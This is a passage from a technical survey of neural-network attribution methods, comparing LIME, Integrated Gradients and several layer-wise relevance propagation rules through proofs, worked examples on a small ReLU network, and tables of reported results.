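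The factor can also hide a feature that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg applied tabular LIME to f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight other features that the model ignores. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. When they changed the width to 0.53, the second coefficient dropped to zero. At that width, the weighted average of x2 inside its bin equals the average outside it, so being in the bin makes no difference to the output on average. They advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients.

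The evidence is thinner for nonlinear models. In one test, a kernel regression was trained on Boston house prices with 13 features, and its LIME coefficients roughly matched the partial derivatives multiplied by the same kind of factor. The kernel width was again 1, and the match is expected to hold only while the width is not too large.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg extended the analysis to arbitrary bins and to the weights used in the actual software. The scores for a linear model are still proportional to its slopes. They also found that the scores depend only on which bins the input falls into. The scores therefore don't reflect changes in the gradient within a bin, and they can change completely when the input crosses a boundary.

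### On/off switches on the example network

Binary LIME gives every switched-off feature a baseline value. If the baseline is zero and the model is linear, f(x) = w·x + c, then the output for a mask z′ is the sum of wi · xi · z′i, plus c. This is already linear in the mask, so LIME fits it exactly whatever the kernel, and the coefficient of feature i is wi · xi, its weight times its input. For the flat model, whose gradient is (3, −1), the coefficients are (240, −20), the input times the gradient. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found approximately the same product for the text version of LIME.

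In a nonlinear model the kernel matters. The example network at (3, 1) has only four masks:

| x1 | x2 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (3, 1) | 4 |
| on | off | (3, 0) | 1 |
| off | on | (0, 1) | 0 |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 0 |

If all four masks have the same weight, least squares gives each feature a coefficient equal to the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For x1 this is (4 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 2.5, and for x2 it is (4 + 0)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Binary LIME therefore ranks x1 first, but the gradient ranks x2 first.

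Narrowing the kernel does not fix this, because the coefficients then become the single-feature drops from the previous section, (4, 3). As the kernel narrows, the mask with both features off loses its weight much faster than the masks with one feature off. Soon only three masks are left to fit, and the linear model has three unknowns, so it fits them exactly. The default kernel for images is already narrow enough here to give (4.00, 3.00), if one ignores the software's small ridge penalty.

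The limit is another attribution method, occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. It takes one model run per feature plus one for the intact input. Its scores need not satisfy completeness. Here the output differs from the baseline output by only 4, but the scores sum to 7 because removing either feature also removes an effect that depends on both.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) contrasts occlusion, which covers one square patch of an image at a time, with LIME, which greys out a random set of superpixels. It notes that grey patches make images unrealistic, and proposes filling the removed regions with content from a generative model instead. This changes the baseline, but the scores still measure the effect of removing features.

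No kernel makes binary LIME approximate the gradient, because the smallest change to a mask removes a whole feature. Dividing each score by the feature's value would turn it into a slope, which could be used to defend the 2020 grouping. This works for linear models, and on the example network the removal effects become (1.33, 3), fairly close to (1, 3), but with equal weights the result is (0.83, 1.5). LIME also does not divide its scores this way, and an image region has no single value to divide by.

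| Method | Flat model (area, age) | Example network at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| C-LIME, σ = 2 | (3, −1) | (0.95, 2.47) |
| Input times gradient | (240, −20) | (3, 3) |
| Binary LIME, zero baseline, equal weights | (240, −20) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Binary LIME, zero baseline, very narrow kernel (occlusion) | (240, −20) | (4, 3) |

### Image LIME and Integrated Gradients

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analysed binary LIME as the image software implements it. The software cuts the photograph into superpixels and hides each one with probability one half. By default it fills a hidden superpixel with its average colour, though the user can choose a fixed colour such as black. It generates 1,000 such images, weights them, fits a linear model with a ridge penalty and usually displays the five superpixels with the highest coefficients.

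They proved that the coefficients settle on a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak for realistic settings. The required number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone exceeds 10^27. The formula for the limit is more useful. With a very wide kernel, a superpixel's score is the average output when it is visible minus the average output when it is hidden. This calculation gave (2.5, 1.5) above.

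For a linear model, the limit is the sum of weight × (pixel − replacement) over the pixels of a superpixel. With black replacement and black encoded as 0, this is the input times the gradient, summed over the superpixel. With the default replacement, the baseline is a blocky version of the photograph. Hiding a superpixel of perfectly uniform colour then changes nothing, so it scores zero however important it is. This is a real weakness because superpixels are fairly uniform by design.

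Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere. With black replacement, LIME gives a score of 1 to a superpixel that contains the whole shape. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). The total therefore falls from about 1 for two superpixels to about 5/16 for five, although they describe the importance as divided evenly.

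For deep networks, they compared LIME with Integrated Gradients, using LIME's replacement image as the baseline and summing the scores over each superpixel. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the photograph. They preferred this average to the gradient at the photograph because a single gradient can be close to zero when a network is confident, and because the output of InceptionV3, a large image network, did not change linearly along the path.

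The comparison listed the five highest-scoring superpixels under each method and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0.05 for lists chosen at random from 60 superpixels. Each value below is for 1,000 images.

| Network | Images | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|
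| 1 hidden layer | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, 88 layers | ImageNet challenge photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121, 121 layers | ImageNet challenge photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3, 159 layers | ImageNet challenge photographs | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 means that the two lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. That is far above chance, but the methods are not interchangeable on large networks. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the scores themselves differ considerably. The link also holds only for smooth models. For a random forest, Integrated Gradients returns zero everywhere, whereas LIME does not.

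### The version behind the 2020 grouping

Adebayo and colleagues ran the open-source image package on photographs cut into 50 segments, with 1,000 samples per explanation. They also tried 5 to 25 segments and found 50 more stable. They therefore used binary LIME, to which the theorem about C-LIME does not apply. Their remark about tabular LIME and linear models probably refers to *Explaining the Explainer*, but the remark leaves out the separate factor for each feature.

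With 50 segments, image LIME is not very local either. A random mask hides 25 segments on average, and about 88% of masks hide between 20 and 30. Across this range, the weights at the default kernel width fall only from about 0.67 to 0.34. The kernel has roughly the same effect as raising each segment's chance of staying visible from 50% to 52%. LIME thus measures the effect of showing a segment when about half of the photograph is hidden, which is very different from the effect of slightly changing the intact photograph.

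This version of LIME belongs with Integrated Gradients in the product group because it approximates the input times the gradient. The argument for this grouping is exact for linear models but only moderately strong for large networks. If Adebayo and colleagues kept the default replacement, their LIME had a different baseline from their Integrated Gradients, which started from black. The two could then disagree even on a linear model. Using C-LIME would have justified placing LIME in the gradient group, but it would have needed over 150,000 model runs for each 224-by-224 photograph instead of 1,000.

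## When LRP-Z and LRP-ε equal the input times the gradient

On a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP-Z returns exactly the input times the gradient if it starts from the logit and includes the biases. LRP-ε returns nearly the same scores if ε is small compared with the values inside the network. The equality fails with most other activation functions, and with some, the LRP scores can become extremely large.

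### The propagation rule

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a set of messages between neighbouring layers. LRP first sets the output's relevance to the output's value. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, and each lower unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives.

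Suppose unit j computes the weighted sum zj = (sum of ai · wij) + bj and outputs aj = f(zj). Here ai is the output of unit i in the layer below, wij is the weight between the two, bj is the bias and f is the activation function. If unit j has relevance Rj, LRP-Z gives unit i the share

(ai · wij / zj) · Rj

A unit that supplied three quarters of zj therefore gets three quarters of Rj. The fraction can be negative or greater than 1, because the weighted inputs may have opposite signs. LRP-ε replaces the denominator zj with zj + ε · sign(zj), which is always at least ε away from zero.

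In the example network, call ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) unit A and ReLU(x1 − x2) unit B. At the input (3, 1), they output 3 and 2. LRP-Z starts with the network's output of 4 and proceeds as follows:

1. The output's weighted inputs are 6 from A and −2 from B, which sum to 4. A gets 6/4 of the relevance, which is 6, and B gets −2/4 of it, which is −2.
2. A's weighted sum is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. Of A's relevance of 6, x1 gets 3/3, x2 gets 1/3 and the bias gets −1/3.
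3. B's weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2. Of B's relevance of −2, x1 gets 3/2 and x2 gets −1/2.

| Source | Relevance | To x1 | To x2 | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Unit B | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

The scores are (3, 3), the same as the input times the gradient. The bias gets −2, as it did in the earlier calculation with Euler's theorem.

### Proof for ReLU networks

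One can prove the equality by induction, working down from the output. Let S be the logit. The claim is that every unit i in every layer has the relevance

Ri = ai · ∂S/∂ai

At the output this is true by definition, because the relevance is S and the derivative of S with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that the claim holds for all units j in some layer. For a unit i in the layer below, LRP-Z gives

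Ri = sum over j of (ai · wij / zj) · Rj = ai · sum over j of wij · (aj / zj) · ∂S/∂aj

The ratio aj/zj is 1 when the ReLU of unit j is active, because aj = zj, and 0 when it is inactive, because aj = 0. The ratio therefore equals the ReLU's derivative at zj. This makes the sum the chain-rule expression for ∂S/∂ai, so Ri = ai · ∂S/∂ai. At the lowest layer the ai are the feature values, so the relevance of feature i is xi · ∂S/∂xi.

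Max-pooling outputs only the largest of several values. Its derivative is 1 for that value and 0 for the others, and LRP gives all the relevance to the same value, so the claim also holds for max-pooling. Convolutions and average pooling are linear operations, which the proof already covers.

The proof uses five premises:

- The gradient keeps its sign.
- The relevance starts at the logit, not at a probability.
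- The denominator zj includes the bias. Otherwise aj/zj is not 1 for an active ReLU.
- ε is zero or negligible.
- Every hidden activation function is a ReLU, or at least has a derivative equal to f(z)/z.

Shrikumar and colleagues published an early version of the proof in 2016. They followed relevance through two consecutive layers and found that the output of the layer in between cancels, leaving a product of weights. The induction above follows *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016), which treats each bias as the weight on a constant input of 1. Ancona and colleagues later extended the argument to other activation functions.

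The result requires the ratio f(z)/z to equal the slope of the activation function f, which happens only if f is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of zeroing them, meets the condition. A ReLU capped at 6, which some neural networks for mobile phones use, does not, because at z = 8 its slope is 0 but its ratio is 6/8.

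LRP-Z and the input times the gradient are equal on a ReLU network, so they have the same weaknesses. For example, both give a score of zero to every feature whose value is zero. In 2016 Kindermans and colleagues showed a related effect on a classifier of handwritten digits with 200 hidden ReLUs. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8. Without noise, the LRP-Z map was crisp, partly because the black background had the value zero. As the noise increased, the plain gradient stayed quite stable, but the LRP-Z map deteriorated because the background pixels were no longer zero and their noise multiplied the gradient.

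### Other activation functions

The chain rule expresses the gradient as a sum over all paths from a feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes f′(z) of the activation functions along it. Ancona and colleagues define a modified derivative that replaces each slope with the ratio f(z)/z. They prove that, if one ignores ε, the LRP score is the feature's value times this modified derivative, whatever the activation function. The proof uses the same induction but omits the step that equates aj/zj with the slope of a ReLU.

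LRP-Z therefore differs from the input times the gradient only in using f(z)/z in place of f′(z). The table compares these two quantities for several activation functions. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth approximation of the ReLU, and SiLU, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, is common in language models.

| Activation function | z | Slope f′(z), for the gradient | Ratio f(z)/z, for LRP-Z |
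|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| SiLU | −2 | −0.091 | 0.119 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.250 | 50.2 |
| Sigmoid | −0.01 | 0.250 | −49.8 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.502 | 69.8 |

Because tanh(0) = 0, tanh(z)/z is the average slope of tanh between 0 and z. Near zero, this average is close to the slope at z. Farther from zero, tanh flattens out, and its slope shrinks much faster than the average. LRP-Z therefore gives credit to a saturated unit, whereas the input times the gradient gives it almost none.

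LRP-Z and the input times the gradient can rank the inputs in opposite orders. Take the function tanh(x1) + 0.5·tanh(x2) at the input (3, 0.5). LRP-Z gives the exact amount each term adds to the output, about (1.00, 0.23). The input times the gradient gives (0.03, 0.20), because tanh is almost flat at 3. On this function LRP-Z is the better measure of contribution, but it does not approximate the input times the gradient.

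**Sigmoid and softplus.** At z = 0 the sigmoid is 0.5 and softplus is about 0.69. Dividing either function's output by a z close to zero gives a huge ratio, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. The ratio also changes sign with z, so a tiny change in the input can turn a large positive score into a large negative one.

Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε produced no meaningful attributions on sigmoid and softplus networks, and they suspect that this ratio is the cause. Even with the stabilizer ε, a sigmoid's ratio can reach about 0.5/ε. A smaller ε therefore makes the spikes larger on a sigmoid network, although it improves the approximation on a ReLU network.

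**SiLU and GELU.** These functions are zero at z = 0 (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*), so they cause no such spikes. For SiLU, the ratio is the sigmoid of z, which is always between 0 and 1. But the slope can be negative, as at z = −2 in the table. LRP-Z is therefore stable on these functions but can differ from the input times the gradient, even in sign.

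### Starting from a probability

If a classifier ends in a sigmoid, LRP can start from the probability p instead of the logit z. This multiplies all the LRP-Z scores by p/z, whereas taking the gradient of the probability multiplies the input times the gradient by p·(1 − p). Suppose the example network's output of 4 is a logit, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. LRP-Z would then return (0.74, 0.74), and the input times the gradient would return (0.05, 0.05). Both are multiples of the logit's scores, (3, 3), so the ranking of the inputs doesn't change.

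The sign may change. At a logit of −1, the probability is 0.27 and p/z is −0.27, so evidence for the class would appear as evidence against it. At a logit of exactly zero, LRP-Z cannot distribute the probability of 0.5 as relevance, because the weighted inputs and the bias sum to zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the value before the final activation. With a softmax, a feature that adds the same amount to every class's logit would still receive a score, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They therefore also adjust each weight in the last layer by subtracting the average of the corresponding weights over all classes.

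### Biases in the denominator

Versions of LRP differ in whether zj includes the bias. Ancona and colleagues include it, citing an equation in the original 2015 paper. Binder and colleagues, including Bach, leave it out of the denominator.

On the example network, only unit A has a bias. Without the bias, A's denominator is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 3. A's relevance is 6, so x1 now gets 3/4 of it, or 4.5, and x2 gets 1/4, or 1.5. Unit B still contributes −3 to x1 and 1 to x2. The scores are (1.5, 2.5) instead of (3, 3), and x2 now ranks first.

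Leaving out the bias has the advantage that the features' scores sum to the output, here 4, because the fractions at each unit sum to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues write that this conservation of relevance requires the bias in the denominator, which is true only if the bias itself counts as a recipient. Otherwise, a bias in the denominator absorbs part of the relevance, as it absorbed −2 above.

Leaving out the bias can reverse the signs of the scores. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2) outputs 1 at the input (1, 2). The weighted inputs are 1 and −2, which sum to −1. Dividing by −1 gives x1 a score of −1 and x2 a score of 2, although raising x1 increases the output and raising x2 decreases it. With the bias in the denominator, x1 gets 1, x2 gets −2, and the bias gets 2. The signs are correct, but the features' scores no longer sum to the output.

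DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, removes the bias in a different way. Its Rescale rule also runs the network on a baseline and replaces each slope with (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's weighted sum at the baseline. It then multiplies the result by the feature's difference from the baseline. The bias cancels in z − z̄, and the scores are complete if the network does not multiply units by one another. With a zero baseline, the single unit above gets (1, −2), which sums to −1, the change in output from 2 at the baseline to 1. The example network gets (1.5, 2.5), the same as LRP without the bias, because unit A outputs zero at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale with a zero baseline equals LRP-Z if the network has no biases and every activation function is zero at zero. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package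 innsight*, report this result without the condition on biases and add that both methods then equal the input times the gradient. The example network is a counterexample, since its input times the gradient is (3, 3).

### The effect of ε

The stabilizer multiplies everything that passes through a unit by a factor between 0 and 1. Since z and sign(z) have the same sign,

z / (z + ε · sign(z)) = |z| / (|z| + ε)

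LRP-ε multiplies each share from LRP-Z by |z|/(|z| + ε), where z is the unit's weighted sum. An active ReLU therefore passes on only that fraction of its signal. A unit whose weighted sum is 100 times ε loses about 1%, a unit at 10 times ε loses about 9%, and a unit at ε loses half.

The factors multiply along each path, so their effect grows with depth. If every weighted sum along a path were 1, an ε of 0.01 would leave 85% of the signal after 16 layers, and an ε of 0.1 would leave 22%. LRP-ε changes the ranking of the features because it damps weakly active units more than strongly active ones, so some paths lose more of the signal than others.

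With ε = 1 on the example network, the output keeps 4/5 of its signal, unit A keeps 3/4 and unit B keeps 2/3. The scores become

- x1: 4/5 · (6 · 3/4 − 3 · 2/3) = 2.00
- x2: 4/5 · (2 · 3/4 + 1 · 2/3) = 1.73

The tie between the features is gone. Unit B is the weaker one and counts against x1 but in favour of x2, so damping it helps x1. The two scores and the bias's share of −1.2 sum to only 2.53, and the other 1.47 of the relevance disappears into the stabilizer. Smaller values of ε do much less damage:

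| Rule | Scores at (3, 1) |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient | (3, 3) |
| LRP-Z, bias in the denominator | (3, 3) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | (2.99, 2.98) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | (2.88, 2.82) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (2.00, 1.73) |
| LRP-Z, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, 2.5) |

A ReLU network does not really need a stabilizer if the denominator zj includes the bias. For an active unit, Rj = zj · ∂S/∂aj, so Rj approaches zero along with zj and the share stays finite. Numerical problems arise only when a program computes Rj and zj separately and then divides one tiny number by the other. If the denominator leaves out the bias, division by zero is a real danger, because an active unit's weighted inputs can sum to zero.

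Some users deliberately choose a larger ε to get cleaner or more effective heat maps, and LRP-ε may then no longer approximate the input times the gradient closely. Binder and colleagues compared ε values of 0.01, 1 and 100 on 5,000 images from each of two large photograph collections. When they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with random colours, the class score fell fastest with an ε of 1 on both collections. They interpret large values of ε as smoothing out small contributions. Their networks contained normalization layers, which the equality proof does not cover, so the best value may differ for other networks.

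### Settings in software and recent studies

Arras and colleagues compute LRP-Z scores by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. Their code leaves the linear layers unchanged and rewrites each activation function f(z) as z · [f(z)/z], treating the bracketed ratio as a constant. The output stays the same, but ordinary backpropagation now multiplies by f(z)/z instead of the slope of f, as in the modified chain rule.

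This approach needs no stabilizer in the linear layers, because it doesn't divide by their weighted sums. Arras and colleagues consider the choice of ε somewhat arbitrary and warn that it can dampen the explanation or add noise. For a variant of LRP designed for language models, their version also ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at every layer.

By contrast, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a fairly large stabilizer, setting ε to 0.1 at every layer. They trained a network with three hidden layers of ReLUs to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model from meteorology. They note that this ε damps units with small weighted sums and smooths the result, which still resembled the input times the gradient. If every weighted sum along a path were 1, the three hidden layers and the output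 would together remove about 32% of the signal.

Higgs and colleagues' printed formula and Ancona and colleagues' sample code both add ε without the sign of z. This makes no difference at a ReLU, because a unit with a negative weighted sum has no relevance to pass on. But a forecast can be negative, and an output of −0.1 would make the denominator in the printed formula zero. The sample code also applies ε only at the activation functions and not at a linear output, so with ε = 1 it would return (2.50, 2.17) on the example network instead of (2.00, 1.73).

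On a ReLU network, the defaults of innsight, the R package that Koenen and Wright describe, meet all the premises of the proof. By default, the package uses LRP-Z, includes the bias in the denominator, ignores the last activation function and gives all the relevance at max-pooling layers to the largest value. For LRP-ε, the default ε is 0.01. An optional setting treats max-pooling layers as average pooling in the backward pass, which avoids the many zeros that max-pooling produces but breaks the equality.

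| Source or software | Bias in the denominator | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | No, as printed | 0.01, 1 and 100 |
| Ancona and colleagues, sample code | Yes | At activation functions only |
| innsight | Yes | None by default, 0.01 with LRP-ε |
| Arras and colleagues | Yes | None in linear layers |
| Higgs and colleagues | Yes, on the usual reading of the formula | 0.1 |

VGG-16, the network in Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, consists of convolutions, ReLUs, max-pooling and fully connected layers. On this network, LRP-Z exactly equals the input times the gradient, as long as the software includes the biases and starts from the logit. LRP-ε approximates this product if ε is small.

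Users can check an unfamiliar package on any small ReLU network with nonzero biases by comparing its LRP-Z scores with the input times the gradient. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the package probably leaves out the bias, adds a stabilizer or starts from a probability. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the biases to zero and checking whether the scores sum to the logit. That check cannot show how a package treats biases, because the denominator is then the same whether or not it includes the bias.

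## LRP rules that do not reduce to the input times the gradient

The name "LRP" can refer to different calculations in different papers. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) use it for a rule that discards all negative weighted inputs, whereas Arras and colleagues use it for LRP-ε with special treatment of some layers. LRP-Z equals the input times the gradient on a ReLU network, but many other LRP rules do not. To place an LRP method in a group, one has to know which rule it applies at each layer.

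### The αβ-rule

The weighted inputs ai · wij of a unit j can be positive or negative. LRP-Z adds them all up in one denominator, while the αβ-rule handles the two signs separately. It gives unit i the share

(α · (ai · wij)⁺ / Pj − β · (ai · wij)⁻ / Nj) · Rj

where (·)⁺ turns negative numbers into zero and (·)⁻ turns positive ones into zero. Pj is the sum of the unit's positive weighted inputs and Nj the sum of its negative ones. Users choose an α of at least 1 and set β = α − 1. If the unit has inputs of both signs and no bias, the shares then sum to Rj.

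With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term drops out and only positive weighted inputs receive relevance. This case is also called the z⁺-rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that two other attribution methods, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop, also use it.

Unit B of the example network, ReLU(x1 − x2), has one positive and one negative weight. At (3, 1) its weighted inputs are 3 and −1, and it outputs 2, which is also its relevance if we explain this unit alone. LRP-Z gives x1 a score of 3/2 · 2 = 3 and x2 a score of −1/2 · 2 = −1, which correctly shows that x2 lowers the output. With α = 1 and β = 0, x1 gets 3/3 · 2 = 2 and x2 gets 0.

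The score of x1 now includes the influence of x2. If x2 rises from 1 to 2, the output falls to 1. LRP-Z then returns (3, −2), so the score of x2 has changed. The α = 1, β = 0 rule returns (1, 0), as if x1 had become less important, although x1 and its weight have not changed.

Three more rules are common in image models:

- The γ-rule adds γ times each positive weight to that weight and then proceeds like LRP-Z. For units that follow a ReLU, γ = 0 gives LRP-Z and a very large γ gives the α = 1, β = 0 rule.
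- The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs and ignores their values and weights. Users apply it to the lowest layers, usually the one that reads the pixels.
- The bounded-input rule is for pixels that must lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h. It replaces each weighted input xi · wij with xi · wij − l · wij⁺ − h · wij⁻, which is never negative, and shares out the relevance in proportion.

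The table applies each rule to unit B, with l = 0 and h = 4 for the bounded-input rule.

| Rule | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-Z | 3 | −1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Flat rule | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded-input rule | 1 | 1 |

Every row sums to 2, so conservation of relevance does not determine the individual scores. The bounded-input rule credits x2 because x2 could have been as high as 4, which would have switched the unit off. This rule and the flat rule can also give a nonzero score to a pixel whose value is zero, which the input times the gradient never does.

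### Non-negative shares and the loss of the upper layers

On the whole example network, 2·A − B, the α = 1, β = 0 rule passes all of the output's relevance, 4, to unit A because B has a negative weight. Unit A's positive weighted inputs are 3 and 1, so the scores are (3, 1). If we change the last layer to 2·A − 2·B, the output falls to 2 and the scores become (1.5, 0.5). Heat-map software usually rescales the scores, so the two maps would look identical, though the input times the gradient changes from (3, 3) to (0, 4).

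Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed that something similar happens in deep networks even when every unit has positive inputs. They represent each layer as a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of unit j's relevance that goes to unit i in the layer below. The map at the input is the product of these matrices times the relevance at the output. Under the α = 1, β = 0 rule, every entry is zero or positive and, if one ignores biases, every nonzero column sums to 1.

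For example, suppose each layer has two units. The first unit passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 20% to the second, while the second unit passes 30% to the first and 70% to the second. The table compares two extreme starting points.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at the first unit | All relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
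| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 4 | (0.63, 0.38) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) |

After eight layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started. Each new column of the product is a weighted average of the previous columns, so it lies between them. The columns therefore move closer together with every layer, and the cone they span shrinks.

When all the columns point in the same direction, the product has rank one, so it equals c·γᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting relevance v gives c times the single number γᵀv. The upper layers then affect only the size and sign of the map. Because the last layer distinguishes the classes, maps for different classes become nearly the same. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues compared the α = 1, β = 0 maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". With both maps scaled from 0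 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. It excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is nonzero in both, as when two units take input from separate parts of the layer below. Dense layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, meet the conditions. With 1-by-1 convolutions, relevance stays at its position in the image, so the columns converge only within each position. Larger convolutions overlap and mix the positions, but more slowly than dense layers do.

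A real network has a limited number of layers, so we can't determine from the theorem how far its maps have converged. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the convergence by inserting random relevance at an upper layer and checking whether the results lower down pointed in the same direction. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network with connections that skip layers) and a small image classifier, using 200 images for each network.

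### Which rules converge

The proof covers the α = 1, β = 0 rule and, with it, Excitation Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition. The special input rules of deep Taylor decomposition also produce only non-negative shares. For other settings of the αβ-rule, the evidence is empirical. The maps still converged with the usual choice of α = 2 and β = 1, and they converged considerably on ResNet-50 with α = 5. Larger values of α avoided convergence but gave noisy maps.

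The theorem does not apply to LRP-Z because its shares can be negative or greater than 1, so a later step can undo the mixing of an earlier one. Suppose that one unit passes on shares of 2 and −1, and the other passes on shares of 3 and −2. Both pairs sum to 1. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (2, −1) after one layer and returns to (1, 0) after a second identical layer. The theorem does not apply to LRP-ε either, because its shares can also be negative.

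Negative shares can prevent convergence but do not always do so, as the results for α = 2 show. One version of DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other, was the only modified backpropagation method in the study that did not converge. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it converged too.

Zheng, Sang and Xu offer a rival explanation for why α = 1, β = 0 maps change so little when random numbers replace the weights. They argue that such rules largely reproduce the input. In a network with random weights, the active units are those whose weight vectors point roughly towards the input. Adding many of these vectors cancels their components perpendicular to the input and leaves the input's direction. The plain gradient adds some of the vectors and subtracts others, so the sum does not reproduce the input. They prove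 the result for random networks with one wide hidden layer.

The two explanations are compatible. Repeated mixing needs many layers, but the input can be reproduced with only one. Zheng and colleagues report that their predictions fit their experiments better, but they drop the factor that keeps relevance constant from their derivation, arguing that software rescales the map anyway. That factor differs from unit to unit, so dropping it can change more than the map's scale. Neither explanation is a reason to put the α = 1, β = 0 rule in the product group.

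### The case for composites

A composite applies different rules at different depths. A typical composite for images uses LRP-Z or LRP-ε in the dense layers near the output, the γ-rule or α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutions, and the flat or bounded-input rule at the pixels. On the example network, LRP-Z at the output followed by the flat rule at the features would give (2, 2), because the flat rule splits unit A's relevance of 6 and unit B's −2 equally between the two features.

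The developers of LRP recommend composites mainly because they reduce noise and improve localization. Grégoire Montavon and colleagues explained the noise reduction in a 2019 overview of the method. They recommend a rule close to the gradient near the output, where single units contribute to several classes. In lower layers, the gradient varies erratically from pixel to pixel, and rules that favour positive inputs spread relevance more evenly over an object.

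Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites in 2020 on photographs with marked objects. They reported that composites localized the objects better and showed clearer differences between classes than a single rule used throughout the network. Localization can be measured as the share of positive relevance that falls on the object. Arras and colleagues cite this study and others to support their view that the αβ- and γ-rules suit convolutions, while LRP-ε works well on language.

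This is good evidence that composites produce cleaner maps, but weaker evidence that the maps explain the model, because a classifier may rely on the background, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. If a photograph contains a single object, even a map that ignores the class can score well on localization. Keeping LRP-Z in the dense layers preserves the class information there, but the convolutions can still lose it. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence for a composite on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer.

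### Transformers: where the products stop adding up

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of one) as a vector. An attention layer updates each token's vector with a weighted sum of value vectors from other tokens. A softmax computes the weights from scores, and each score is the dot product of a query vector from the receiving token and a key vector from the other token. Normalization layers subtract the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divide the result by the entries' standard deviation.

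Ameen Ali and colleagues, who extended LRP to transformers in 2022, identified attention and normalization as the main places where the input times the gradient fails to conserve relevance. A more general form of Euler's theorem shows why. If multiplying all inputs by t multiplies the output by t to the power k, the products of input and gradient sum to k times the output. For ReLU networks without biases, k = 1, so the products sum to the output.

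A normalization layer has k = 0 because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, which leaves the result unchanged. For example, the vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Small changes to either entry don't change this result, so the gradient and both products of input and gradient are zero. The relevance disappears, except for a tiny remainder that arises because real layers add a constant to the variance.

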